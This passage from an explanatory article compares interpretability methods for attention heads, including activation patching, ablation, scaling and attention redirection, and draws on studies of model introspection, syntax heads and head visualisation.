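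Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a run on another input, so the experimenter can choose which information changes by choosing that input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching in outputs from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while using an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. Zeroing a head removes all the information the head carries, including both of these.

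Patching replaces a head's output with its output from one other run, which can differ from the original run in a single respect, whereas mean ablation uses an average over many runs. Patching can also either remove a signal from a run that has it or add the signal to a run that lacks it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used both directions to study whether models can report changes to their own internal vectors. They showed a model ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The text was the same whether or not they added the vector, so the runs differed only inside the model.

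An optimiser selected 32 middle-layer heads in each direction. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. The table shows how often the model named any position, right or wrong.

| Run | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector added | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No vector added, gate outputs from an altered run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Vector added | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
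| Vector added, gate outputs from an unaltered run | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

Removing the signal from the gate heads closed 85 to 94 per cent of the gap between the two unpatched runs, while adding it closed 60 to 86 per cent. Random heads from the same layers had smaller effects. But the optimiser chose a separate set of heads for each direction, and the two sets shared only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, so the experiment doesn't show that one set is both necessary and sufficient.

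Zou and colleagues also found one or two later heads in each model, which they called router heads, that influence *which* position the model names. They copied gate outputs from a run with the vector at one position and router outputs from a run with it at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of all trials and the gate heads' position in only 3 to 5 per cent. This is direct evidence that the router heads' outputs carry information about position. Zeroing these heads could have shown that correct answers depend on them, but scaling a head's output can't change which position it indicates.

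Patching is the better test of what information a head carries when the experimenter can construct two inputs that differ only in that information. It does not test the parts of the head's output that are the same in both runs. Scaling is more practical when no matched input exists, as with long worked solutions in mathematics. It also shows more directly how a behaviour changes with the strength of a head's output.

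### Redirecting attention

A third kind of experiment changes where a head reads from. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small whose attention tends to go from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" (about the flower) or "made" (about the bed). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed" in this example.

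A score of 1 means the model's preference matches its preference for a sentence containing only the subject, and 0 means it matches its preference for one containing only the other noun. If these heads determined what the model takes to be the subject, scaling their outputs should have lowered the score below 0.5, but it fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

Timkey and Linzen also compared the heads with random sets of four, measuring the difference between forcing attention onto the subject and forcing it onto the other noun. On the chosen word pairs, random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 per cent of resampled comparisons, above their 5 per cent threshold. On the model's predictions for its whole vocabulary, the figure was 3.5 per cent, so the evidence that these heads have a special influence is mixed. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also represent the subject elsewhere, or that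 the heads mattered more earlier in training. As with removal, a small effect doesn't show that the heads do nothing.

Redirection can have a much larger effect when the model has fewer alternatives. Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to attend to the token after an unaltered word. The model then named the new position in 63 per cent of trials in Qwen3, 70 per cent in Llama and 36 per cent in Gemma, and the original position in 2, 4 and 28 per cent, respectively.

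Redirecting attention also takes it away from something else. *Inherited Heads* (2026) measured this in Ultravox, a language model that processes speech, by raising the attention scores of one stretch of audio. Only 17 per cent of the added attention came from the other stretches, while 42 per cent came from the written prompt and 41 per cent from the attention sink, a token that collects much of a head's attention regardless of the text. An effect may therefore come from the loss of attention elsewhere. This problem applies to the fall from 0.94 to 0.72, but Timkey and Linzen's comparison between the two nouns largely avoids it because both conditions block the same remaining words.

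Blocking attention to particular tokens is more selective. Saha Roy studied how the model chooses between similar diagnosis codes and found a head that attended to earlier mentions of the similar code. Blocking its attention to those mentions removed all of its effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to matched other tokens removed none. Redirection and blocking are better for testing claims about where a head gets its information, while scaling is better for measuring how much the model depends on the head's whole output.

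### Claims about what a head computes

Even an experiment that changes a head's content shows only what the head does on the prompts tested. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. Earlier research had described one of these heads as measuring the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. An experimenter who scaled it in a test of line lengths would change all three behaviours but observe only the effect on measuring line width.

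A description can also fit most examples and still be wrong for edge cases. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although its treatment of years had seemed to cover 1000 to 1999.

Another head seemed to pick out places that don't belong. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, it attended more to the single foreign city than to any of the others. In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's examples did not involve places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they had isolated only part of what the head does. For most heads, the defensible claim will be similarly limited to what the head does on the kind of prompt tested.
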